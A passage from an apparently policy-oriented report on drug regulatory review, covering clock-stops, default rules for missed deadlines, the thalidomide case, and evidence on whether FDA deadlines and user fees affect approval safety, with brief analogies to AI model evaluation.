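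Later comparisons also show the EMA taking longer in total. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (2026) covers drugs that the FDA or EMA approved between 2014 and 2018. According to RAPS, the median review took 9.6 months at the FDA, 14.1 at the EMA, 9.2 in Japan, and between 11 and 12 in Canada and Australia. The EMA's median, about 430 days, is close to its recent averages for the whole procedure, so it almost certainly includes clock-stops.

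The FDA's speed advantage seems to hold even when repeat reviews are counted. An older study of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, which RAPS reported on at the time, found that the FDA was faster than the European and Canadian agencies even though many products needed more than one round of review.

The 39 per cent gap in the Annals study is out of date, because Switzerland has since caught up. Bujar, Dalla Torre di Sanguinetto and colleagues (2023) found in *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* that Swissmedic's median approval time fell from 520 days in 2019 to 392 in 2021. The law firm Walder Wyss, summarising an annual study of regulators in *Swissmedic* (2026), gives 413 days for Swissmedic and 448 for the EMA in 2025.

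### Thoroughness or hidden delay?

If the clock could not stop, a reviewer who found a serious gap in the evidence late in the review would have to approve the drug despite the gap, or refuse a drug that one more analysis might have shown to be safe. A pause removes that pressure. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly requesting more data. Stopping the clock also prevents a slow applicant from using up most of the 210 days preparing its answers and leaving the agency a week to read them.

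Patients wait through every day of a review, including days when the clock is stopped, whichever side is responsible. An agency that publishes only its active time looks equally fast whether companies pause for one month or six. Companies are not solely to blame for the stopped time, because the length of a pause depends partly on how many questions the assessors ask and how necessary those questions are.

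Generous pauses can also reward a company for applying too early. The company gets a place in the queue and a detailed expert critique of its evidence, then has months to fill the gaps. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) lists competition, investors' timetables and companies misjudging their own readiness as typical reasons for applying early.

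One study examined 47 European applications that failed between 2021 and 2025. The committee refused 16 of them after an average of 523 days, compared with about 349 for a full procedure with pauses of normal length. All 16 exceeded the standard time, mainly because of these pauses, called clock-stops, which averaged 191 days. In 13 of the 16, the committee objected to the design of the clinical studies. Six months is rarely long enough to run a new trial, so a longer pause could have done little for most of these applications. Companies withdrew the other 31, and 20 of those withdrawals came after day 180, when the assessors had done most of their work.

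These findings are good evidence that weak applications often fail even after a long pause. They are not good evidence that a long pause indicates a weak application, because the average clock-stop for the refused applications was slightly shorter than the average for all applications in 2022 and 2023. Pennings and colleagues also work for a consultancy that advises companies on applications, so they have a commercial interest in stressing preparation.

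There is some evidence that early advice shortens pauses. The EMA's PRIME scheme provides extra support during the development of medicines for unmet medical needs. Among the gene, cell and tissue therapies that Alaburde and colleagues studied, the first clock-stop lasted a median of 58 days for products in the scheme and 169 days for the rest. But the EMA chooses the most promising candidates for PRIME, and these might have had shorter pauses even without the extra support.

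On balance, the European record favours keeping clock-stops but limiting them and requiring companies to justify extensions. The stricter policy has cut weeks from the average pause, and refusals of extra time did not at first drive companies away. Nobody has yet shown whether the policy has changed the quality of the committee's decisions. The written limits date from 2009 and were the same in 2025 as in 2022, when pauses peaked. The difference by 2025 was that the committee had begun to refuse extensions.

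## What happens when the time runs out?

Some reviews run past their deadline even after clock-stops and extensions have postponed it. The default rule then determines what happens, and the five main kinds are deemed approval, deemed refusal, a waiting period, a penalty on the agency, and no consequence. The first three determine what the applicant may do, while the last two concern only the agency, so a single law can keep a product off the market and also fine the agency for the delay.

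### The five rules in law

Pre-market review of American drugs began with deemed approval. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) let an application for a new drug take effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials acted. They could postpone that date to day 180 at the latest by writing to the company. To keep the drug off the market for good, they had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect. The FDA's *Part II*, a history of the Act, describes this as pre-market approval, although a company could sell a drug that nobody at the agency had approved.

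The EU's Services Directive of 2006 has a similar rule, called tacit authorisation, for businesses that need a permit to provide a service. The authority must set a time limit in advance and can extend it once if the case is complex. If it doesn't reply in time, the permit counts as granted. Member states can choose a different rule for an overriding reason of public interest, and the directive doesn't cover healthcare.

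Under deemed refusal, the applicant must wait until the agency agrees. In its strict form, a missed deadline counts as a refusal that the applicant can challenge. In England, for example, a developer can appeal if the council has not decided a planning application in time. More often, the agency continues its review after the deadline. American drug law now works this way, since the U.S. Code's *New drugs* forbids selling a new drug without an approval in effect.

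When a waiting period ends, the applicant can proceed without having been approved. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the American competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the companies must supply it and then usually wait another 30 days. The authorities have to go to court to stop the merger. They can also sue after the merger has gone through, because they never approved it.

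American law has a similar rule for human trials of new drugs. A company can start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its plans, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The FDA can also halt a trial that has begun. Voluntary testing of AI models tends to work much the same way.

Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, forfeits a quarter of the evaluation fee if it exceeds the legal time limit, which is 255 working days for a standard application for a new medicine. The medicine still stays off the market until the regulator decides.

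Many deadlines have no stated consequence. The U.S. Congress set the FDA's current 180-day deadline in the *Drug Amendments of 1962* without a penalty for missing it.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. The drug was already popular in Europe, and the application included glowing reports from there. The historian Warsh (2018) writes that the FDA therefore considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey.

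Unless Kelsey acted by 11 November, Merrell could start selling the drug. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that reviewers got a reminder on day 59 of every application, because anyone who forgot one would have approved it by accident. She understood that this had happened once.

Reviewers could avoid the deadline by telling the company that its application was incomplete. They had to list specific deficiencies, but an objection from the chemist, the pharmacologist or the medical officer was enough. All three found problems with thalidomide. Merrell had sent about 30 doctors' reports, and Kelsey thought most were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might explain why large doses had not hurt them.

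Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* dates Kelsey's first letter to 10 November, which was day 59. The letter reset the clock for another 60 days without approving or rejecting the drug. Merrell sent more information, and the reviewers found more gaps. The 1938 Act did not allow officials to postpone an application beyond day 180, but in practice the FDA could gain more time by asking for further information, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* notes. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962, 542 days after submitting it.

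The most important evidence arrived after the first deadline. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* published a doctor's letter about patients who had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. Kelsey read it about a month later. She reasoned that if a drug could damage an adult's nerves within a few months, it might also harm a fetus, and asked what happened when women took it during pregnancy. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy.

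The company pressed Kelsey throughout. It had hoped to start selling the drug by Christmas 1960, the best season for sedatives, and then faced missing a second Christmas. On 30 November 1961 it told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. If Kelsey had let the first deadline pass, Americans could have been buying the drug for more than a year by then.

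The review deadline applied only to sales, however. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that companies gave to qualified experts for research, and Merrell sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors under this exemption. The company told some of them that the drug was about to go on sale and that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records. The FDA later traced about 17 affected births in the United States, at least seven of them involving tablets from abroad. Kelsey thought there were probably few others, though nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) praised her for keeping thalidomide off the market, but added that many patients had received it as an investigational drug and that this stage needed new safeguards.

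### Why Congress required positive approval

Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old rule, so the case did not prove that deemed approval let dangerous drugs through. But it showed how much the rule depended on an alert reviewer willing to write the same unwelcome letter repeatedly. It also won enough votes in Congress to pass a drug bill that had begun as Senator Estes Kefauver's attempt to lower prices. According to the introduction to another FDA oral history, with Theodore Ellenbogen, there would probably have been no law without the tragedy.

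The senator who presented the bill on 23 August 1962 justified positive approval mainly by the FDA's workload, citing the volume of applications, the growing complexity of new drugs and the shortage of staff (Congressional Record, 1962). Kelsey remembered that when she joined, only 12 or 13 medical officers reviewed new drugs, some of them half-time. A shortage of reviewers made it more likely under deemed approval that an unexamined drug would go on sale, whereas under positive approval it would delay drugs instead.

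Deemed approval also made mistakes difficult to reverse. Before an application took effect, officials could refuse it because they had too little information to judge the drug's safety. Afterwards, they could suspend it only if they gave the company a chance to be heard and found that the drug was unsafe or that the application contained an untrue statement. So a missed deadline moved the burden of proof from the company to the government. The 1962 law let the FDA withdraw a drug if new evidence meant the company could no longer show it was safe. It also let the health secretary suspend an approval immediately if the drug was an imminent hazard.

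The new law allowed the FDA to demand the results of animal and other early tests before anyone tested a drug on people. The U.S. Congress let drugs already on the market stay there by treating applications that had taken effect under the old rule as approved. That would have included any application that took effect only because an official missed the deadline.

The Senate kept a 180-day limit so that "bureaucratic inertia or inability to act" would not hold up useful drugs. The limit did little to prevent delays, and reviews in the late 1980s took 29 months. The default rule was only partly responsible, because the 1962 law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and applications grew much larger. Kelsey recalled that the thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about the size of a big-city telephone directory, while later applications filled 150 to 200. But late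 decisions now harmed patients and companies, while the FDA faced no automatic penalty until the PDUFA goals gave it a reason to hurry.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

American chemicals law made a similar change more than 50 years later. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it started making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If it took no action, the company could go ahead.

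The company had to hand over the safety data it had, but it generally did not have to run new tests before giving notice. To restrict the chemical for lack of data, the EPA also had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment would be exposed to large amounts of it. This gave companies a reason to test less, since any new result might help the EPA object.

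In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so the EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before manufacture can begin. A lack of information alone is enough to justify restrictions. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must normally refund the company's fee, but it must still make the decision, and the company must wait until it does.

Since then, many reviews have taken longer than 90 days. Companies often agree to suspend the review period, which means the EPA is not formally late and owes no refund. They agree because a favourable decision is usually worth more to them than a refund.

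### Comparing the cost of the two defaults

A simple model can compare deemed approval with deemed refusal. Assume that reviewers who finish on time always decide correctly, and that late reviewers also reach the right answer in the end. The default rule then matters only when a review is late. The model needs four quantities:

- *u* is the share of submissions that are unsafe.
- *q* is the chance that a review is late.
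- *H* is the harm an unsafe product does before the agency removes it.
- *D* is the cost of keeping a safe product off the market until the agency decides.

Deemed approval causes a loss when a late submission is unsafe, so its expected loss per submission is *q* × *u* × *H*. Deemed refusal causes a loss when a late submission is safe, so its expected loss per submission is *q* × (1 − *u*) × *D*.

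Suppose an agency receives 100 submissions, of which 5 per cent are unsafe, and 20 per cent of reviews are late. Releasing an unsafe product causes 100 units of harm and delaying a safe one causes 2. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative. On average, the 20 late reviews concern one unsafe product and 19 safe ones, so deemed approval causes 100 units of harm and deemed refusal causes 38.

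| Illustrative case, per 100 submissions | Unsafe products reviewed late | Safe products reviewed late | Cost of deemed approval | Cost of deemed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 19 | 100 | 38 |
| Harm falls from 100 to 20 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 38 |
| Cost of delay rises from 2 to 10 | 1 | 19 | 100 | 190 |
| Reviews are late twice as often | 2 | 38 | 200 | 76 |
| A fifth of late submissions are unsafe | 4 | 16 | 400 | 32 |

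Deemed approval has the lower expected loss when *u* is less than *D* / (*D* + *H*), which is just under 2 per cent with the starting values. The chance of a late review does not affect which rule is better, because more late reviews raise the expected loss under both rules in the same proportion.

The last row drops the assumption that late submissions are as safe as the rest. Reviewers often take longest over the products that worry them, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. When they do, the average safety of all submissions is a poor guide to what a default rule will let through.

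The best rule also depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. If an agency can quickly close a badly run business, *H* is small and deemed approval may be sensible. *H* is much larger for a drug that causes permanent injuries, or for an AI model that anyone can download and whose copies the developer cannot get back.

### How applicants and agencies respond

In the model so far, lateness and the quality of submissions are fixed, but the default rule can affect both. When silence means approval, officials have a strong reason to finish on time. Suppose only 5 per cent of reviews are late under deemed approval and 40 per cent are late under deemed refusal. With the other starting values unchanged, the loss per 100 submissions is 25 units under deemed approval and 76 under deemed refusal.

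This is the best argument for deemed approval, but it assumes that officials finish sooner without checking less. They can also meet the deadline on paper by finding applications incomplete, as the FDA did. And a company with a doubtful product has more reason to apply if the product might be approved unexamined. If the unsafe share rose from 5 to 15 per cent under deemed approval, the cost would rise to 75 units, and the rule would lose almost all of its advantage.

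Deemed refusal gives applicants a reason to send a complete file and answer questions quickly, since they lose sales while they wait. It also lets the agency put off a difficult decision without taking the blame for a dangerous product. Few people notice when a good drug arrives a year late, because the patients it would have helped rarely know about it.

Waiting periods push agencies to sort cases early. The competition authorities let most mergers through and make detailed requests only about the few that worry them. Merging companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, which gives the authorities another 30 days and may spare the companies a long investigation. A waiting period also does less damage than deemed approval when the agency can act afterwards, because stopping a harmful product sooner reduces *H*, though this helps little if the harm is already done.

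A penalty on the agency discourages late reviews without releasing anything unexamined. The penalty must be large enough to matter, but a large one encourages officials to refuse a product, or approve it too readily, just before the deadline. A single penalty like Australia's also stops working once the deadline has passed, because the regulator has already forfeited its quarter of the fee. Its staff may then do better to turn to applications that are still on time.

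## Do deadlines make decisions worse?

An official who decides just before a deadline may have finished the work or run out of time. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened in a particular case, so researchers compare whether drugs the FDA approved shortly before a goal date later had more safety problems than other drugs. They usually look for withdrawals from the market for safety reasons and new black-box warnings, the most serious warnings an American drug label can carry.

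### Approvals just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, started the argument. They collected approval times for the new molecular entities that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. PDUFA introduced its goal dates in 1992, so the earlier decades showed how the agency timed its decisions when it faced no penalty for being late.

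The researchers estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in a given month if it has not already done so. Simply counting each month's approvals would mislead, because fewer drugs are still waiting as the months pass. If 100 drugs are waiting at the start of month ten and the agency approves 30 of them that month, the hazard is 30 per cent. If the hazard in month eight is 6 per cent, the hazard ratio of month ten to month eight is five. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) explains the method, a Cox model. It estimates such ratios without assuming how the chance of approval rises and falls during a review, and it can allow for differences between drugs, such as which company applied.

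Once the goal dates were in force, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*. It was 2.7 times as likely to approve a drug in those two months as in the two months after the deadline. Approvals had not clustered this way before 1992.

The near-deadline drugs also had more problems later. They were three times as likely as other drugs to leave the market, twice as likely to lose one or more dosage forms, such as a particular tablet, and two to seven times as likely to get a black-box warning. The researchers checked whether these drugs had looked riskier from the start. The drugs were no more likely than others to have gone to an advisory committee, to be the first of their class, or to treat a disease that put many people in hospital.

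### The FDA's objections and the corrected figures

Janet Woodcock, the FDA's director of drug evaluation, dismissed the idea that deadlines affected safety. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes her as saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready."

The agency also said that it could not reproduce the results. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the goal date, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports. If so, the drugs approved at other times would be a small and unusual comparison group. But in the researchers' data, only about 28 per cent of drugs fell in the near-deadline window.

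The FDA and the researchers were probably counting from different dates. The researchers appear to have measured each review from the first submission. If the FDA rejected a drug and later approved it on the goal date for its resubmission, the agency would count that approval as close to a deadline, but the researchers would not.

Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and two co-authors published their criticisms in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where the study had appeared. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said some were missing from the FDA's records too, and put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn,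 compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent.

So the main finding still held, but the ratio fell from almost five to three and depended on very few drugs. The percentages correspond to about 13 near-deadline drugs with serious problems and 11 in the comparison group. If three of those 13 had really belonged in the comparison group, the ratio would have fallen to about two.

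### A larger test in 2012

Four years later Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data, outcomes and checks. They first looked at timing, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under PDUFA, the hazard ratio was 17.5 in month six, when the deadline fell, compared with 2.1 in month four and 1.5 in month eight. The ratios for the years before PDUFA are almost exactly the reciprocals of these (0.057 in month six, for example), so each ratio in effect compares the same month of a review with and without a deadline.

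Approvals of standard drugs bunched in month 12 while the goal was 12 months. After Congress shortened the goal in 1997, they bunched in month 10. This shift is strong evidence that the deadline caused the bunching, although the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant.

Approvals also peak three months after the deadline, in month nine for priority drugs and month 13 for standard drugs on the ten-month clock, when an extended goal date would fall. Some of the drugs that the researchers counted as approved at other times therefore probably faced a deadline too. If deadline pressure harms decisions, counting those drugs in the wrong group would make the harm look smaller than it is.

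The researchers then compared how near-deadline drugs and others fared after approval. The table gives their results, with approximate 95 per cent ranges calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Outcome after approval | Drugs analysed | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 337 | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 337 | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
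| Safety alerts | 247 | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 337 | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the ranges are wide. This is especially true for withdrawals, which are rare, so the true effect on them could be anywhere from modest to very large.

These estimates account for several rival explanations. New kinds of drug might be both harder to review and riskier, so the models include priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. They also include the company's previous approvals, in case experienced companies had an easier relationship with the FDA, and the disease itself, which largely determines which FDA division does the review. The researchers also tried windows other than two months, and compared near-deadline drugs both with matched drugs approved at other times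 and with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1992. The size of the effect varied, but near-deadline drugs did not have significantly fewer problems in any of the tests.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the label. The label tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for, so a hurried label could make a sound drug more dangerous. In a 2003 survey by the health department's Inspector General, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The researchers also found that the agency sent fewer drugs to advisory committees once it had deadlines. Near-deadline drugs seemed the least likely to be sent, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

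FDA economists also challenged this study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that its data contained clear errors and that its models left out obvious confounding variables, factors that could affect both when a drug was approved and how safe it later proved to be. After they corrected the data and added such factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant or robust. The fact that Nardinelli worked for the agency under criticism does not make the corrections wrong.

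A study with so few serious events can easily miss a moderate effect, so a non-significant result does not show that deadlines are harmless. But a finding that disappears under a different set of reasonable controls is weak evidence of cause. The bunching of approvals near deadlines is much less controversial, since the FDA argued in its own defence that most approvals come at or just before the goal date.

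### Two studies from 2017

The FDA economists also looked for factors in a drug's review that could have predicted later safety problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. Eleven of them left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. RAPS reported that neither the size of the clinical trials nor closeness to the goal date predicted these events. Priority review and a boxed warning at the time of approval did predict them.

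The researchers concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen most of these problems from the data they had, and so might not have been able to prevent them. If so, an extra month of reading would rarely help. But the researchers tested only variables that are easy to quantify. An odd pattern in a few patients' liver tests might alarm a careful reviewer without affecting any of those variables.

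Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, which covered drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They had no connection to the earlier dispute over data errors. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, and identified 123 events affecting 71 drugs over a median of 11.7 years. According to the BMJ's summary, 52 drugs, or 23.6 per cent, were approved within 60 days of their deadline.

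After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that near-deadline drugs had 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.1. They also found more events among drugs with accelerated approval, a route that lets the FDA rely on early signs of benefit. Psychiatric drugs had the highest rate. Janet Fricker reported for the cancer news site ecancer that the researchers called for further study of near-deadline approval.

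The study's main advantage is its broader set of outcomes, which provides 123 events to analyze rather than a few dozen. That breadth also makes the result harder to interpret, because only three of the drugs left the market and a safety communication can concern a much smaller risk than a withdrawal. The study supports a link between late decisions and later safety action, but it cannot establish whether the deadline caused the problems.

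### Are late decisions simply the hard ones?

Reviewers often spend longest on the drugs that worry them, so the drugs still under review in the last weeks are not a random sample. If the worrying drugs are also more dangerous, near-deadline approvals will have a poor safety record even if the deadline does no harm.

For example, suppose that 80 of 100 drugs are easy to judge and 20 are hard. Serious problems will emerge in 2 per cent of the easy drugs and 15 per cent of the hard ones, however long reviewers study them. Reviewers approve 60 easy drugs early, then approve the other 20 easy drugs and all the hard ones in the last two months. Serious problems will emerge in 2 per cent of the early approvals and 8.5 per cent of the late ones. The late rate is more than four times as high, although haste caused none of the problems.

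There is good evidence that troublesome drugs take longer to review. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) covers 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. Among the 260 most recently approved, the time before the FDA's first safety action was about a sixth as long for drugs whose reviews had lasted more than 400 days. It is more plausible that reviewers had noticed something that made these drugs difficult to judge than that the long reviews made them dangerous.

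Difficulty doesn't seem to explain everything, however. If it did, drugs approved after the deadline should have the worst record, because the hardest cases take longest. But drugs approved near the deadline had a worse record than other drugs as a group, and Carpenter and colleagues found in their methods paper that this record differed substantially even from that of drugs approved after the deadline.

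This seems to suggest that haste is to blame, but drugs approved after the deadline are also an unusual group. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks and Shamsuddin, 2014) examined 302 applications for new molecular entities. The FDA eventually approved 222 of them, but nearly a third of those (71) needed at least one resubmission. The median extra delay was 435 days, long enough for a company to run another trial, change the dose or drop a risky use. Reviewers had more evidence on these drugs as well as more time, so the drugs' better record does not show what a few more weeks of review would have done for a drug approved near the deadline.

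Statistical controls and matching can remove only recorded differences between drugs. Researchers can match two drugs by disease, priority status and company, but not by how uneasy the reviewers felt. The comparison with drugs at the same stage before 1992 comes closest to isolating the deadline's effect, because it holds review length constant while the deadline changes. But the FDA also hired many more reviewers after 1992, and methods of detecting side effects improved.

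Another gap in all the safety studies is that they include only approved drugs. Reviewers can also meet the goal date by refusing a drug, which returns the work to the company. Carpenter and colleagues left refused drugs out, partly because the FDA does not publish consistent data on them. These studies therefore cannot show whether deadlines lead reviewers to refuse good drugs that they would have approved with another month.

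### Rushing without a legal deadline

Officials also hurry to meet dates that no law has set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines thousands of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nearly 19 per cent came in December, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In the United States, approvals were also about 45 per cent more frequent in the last ten days of a month than in the rest of it.

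The regulators have different formal time limits, and as far as the researchers know, none judges staff by their output for the calendar year. The FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues therefore attribute the surges to "desk-clearing", in which officials try to finish their work before a natural break. Approvals rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere. They also rose before the Lunar New Year in a group of Asian countries but not in the West, though that group includes Japan, which celebrates the New Year on 1 January.

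Drugs approved in December in the United States and the EU had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The American estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, while the European estimate was well within it. Reports also rose with the size of the December rush. When December's share of a year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, American drugs approved that month had about 10 per cent more reports each.

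Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. The researchers could adjust for this in the American data, and the pattern remained. To test whether companies were timing weak applications to come up for decision during the December rush, they worked out when the FDA should have decided on each drug under its goal date. Drugs due in December had no more reports than others, so the excess was linked to the month in which the FDA actually approved a drug.

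This is better evidence of rushing than the near-deadline studies, because the end of the year has no obvious connection to how difficult a drug is to review. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review. Officials might still put off awkward decisions until the end of the year for reasons that do not appear in the data. Adverse-effect reports are also a weaker measure of harm than withdrawals, since anyone can file one and a report does not prove that the drug caused the effect.

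That weakness also affects the estimate of deaths. Cohen and colleagues multiply 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 reports per drug and treat 20 per cent of the total as excess, which gives roughly 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6 per cent of American reports concern a death, so the estimate comes to about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise it to 9,000. The calculation treats each extra report of a death as a death that a slower review would have prevented, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and Cohen and colleagues accept that they cannot say whether the rush does more harm than good overall.

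One explanation for why hurried officials approve drugs instead of refusing them is that agencies publicise how many drugs they approve, while a refusal brings immediate protests from companies and patients. If an agency received as much credit for a sound refusal as for an approval, its officials might not favour approval when hurried.

### A short clock and a fixed date

A deadline can harm a decision by giving reviewers too little time, or by making them stop on a particular day whether or not the work is finished. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who gives professors 30 minutes to grade each term paper. A professor who normally takes 15 minutes will not notice the rule, but one who takes an hour will have to skip part of the grading. A longer limit would help the slower professor, but grading would still be rushed at the end for any paper that needed more time than the new limit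 allowed.

The near-deadline studies are mostly about the effect of a fixed date. A drug approved in month ten has had a longer review than one approved in month seven, so its problems cannot come from having fewer days. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had about half as many safety events as the rest. This shows that a quick review need not be careless, but not that quick reviews are safer, because the drugs reviewed quickly were probably the clearest cases.

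The best evidence on how limited time affects reviewers' decisions comes from patents. The US patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they are promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used this rule to study the same examiners through successive promotions. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less closely and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

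The patent study follows the same examiners over time, so its result can't be explained by lenient examiners happening to have less time. Experience is also a less likely explanation, because it builds up gradually, while the hours fall at each promotion. But promotion can bring more independence, which might make an examiner more generous. Patent law requires examiners to justify a rejection, so granting the patent is the easier way to save time. Drug companies, by contrast, have to prove their case, so an FDA reviewer who is short of time can more easily refuse. The patent study therefore shows that less time leads to less checking, but not that it would always lead to more approvals.

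The remedies differ as well. A longer deadline or more staff can fix a review period that is too short. When a fixed date causes a rush, decisions need to be spread out or the rushed ones looked at again. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Alternatively, an agency could give drugs approved in the December rush a final check in January before they go on sale. An outside reviewer of a frontier model could face both problems at once, with only a few weeks to work and a launch date already set.

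The pressure a deadline creates also depends on the penalty for missing it. In a mathematical model of an agency under a deadline, Carpenter and Justin Grimmer found that doubling the penalty could multiply errors by four or more. This result is theoretical, not a measurement of the FDA. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the FDA's main penalty for missing a single deadline is criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups. If he is right, much of the pressure could remain even if a legislature removed the financial penalty.

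### What faster approval gained

PDUFA also brought patients new medicines much sooner. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), by the economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues, estimates that this faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit on the harm is about 56,000 years of life lost, based on the drugs that companies submitted in PDUFA's first two five-year periods and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even subtracting that loss from the lowest estimate of the gain leaves a net gain of about 84,000 years of life.

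The economists calculated that earlier sales were worth between $14 billion and $31 billion to companies and consumers, then converted that value into years of life. They did not count patients whose lives a drug had extended. Their estimate of the loss includes only harm from withdrawn drugs, not from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The extra reviewers were also partly responsible for the faster access.

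Even so, the gain would have to be badly overstated for PDUFA to have done more harm than good. The near-deadline studies do not contradict this, because they compare drugs within the faster system rather than comparing that system with the old one. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have brought a net benefit, but they object that some of the harm fell on the patients the law was supposed to help.

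Most of the gain came from cutting more than a year off the typical review, while the suspected harm comes from the last few weeks before the deadline. In principle, an agency could keep nearly all of the gain and avoid much of the harm. In Carpenter's corrected data, giving each near-deadline drug another month would have lengthened the average review by only about eight days. But reviewers and companies would soon come to expect the extra month. When Congress moved the deadline for standard drugs in 1997, the bunching moved with it, so the end of a routine extra month would probably become the new deadline.

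## What changes when the applicant pays for the review?

Companies waiting for a decision from the FDA provide much of the money that helps it meet its deadlines. This money pays for more reviewers, but it also gives applicants a say in how the agency works.

### What companies pay

Drug companies pay an application fee when they submit a new drug and a programme fee every year for certain drugs already approved. By law the FDA must set the rates so that application fees bring in 20 per cent of the revenue and programme fees 80 per cent, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Device fees depend on the route to market, and small companies pay a quarter of the usual rate for the three routes below. The table gives the main rates for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

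| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Drug application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Yearly programme fee for an approved drug | $442,213 | $416,857 |
| Device, premarket approval | $579,272 | $636,732 |
| Device, De Novo | $173,782 | $191,020 |
| Device, 510(k) | $26,067 | $28,653 |

The programme fees keep the FDA's income steady. From fiscal 2015 to 2024, the agency received the equivalent of 45 to 82 full application fees a year. If it had relied on those fees alone, it would have had to shrink in years when it received fewer of them.

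The fees give the FDA little direct reason to approve a drug. A company pays for its application whatever the decision. A newly approved drug brings in another programme fee, but a formula in the law sets the total the FDA aims to collect, so an extra product mostly lowers the rate for everyone. Patent offices have a stronger incentive to approve, because they collect renewal fees only on the patents they grant.

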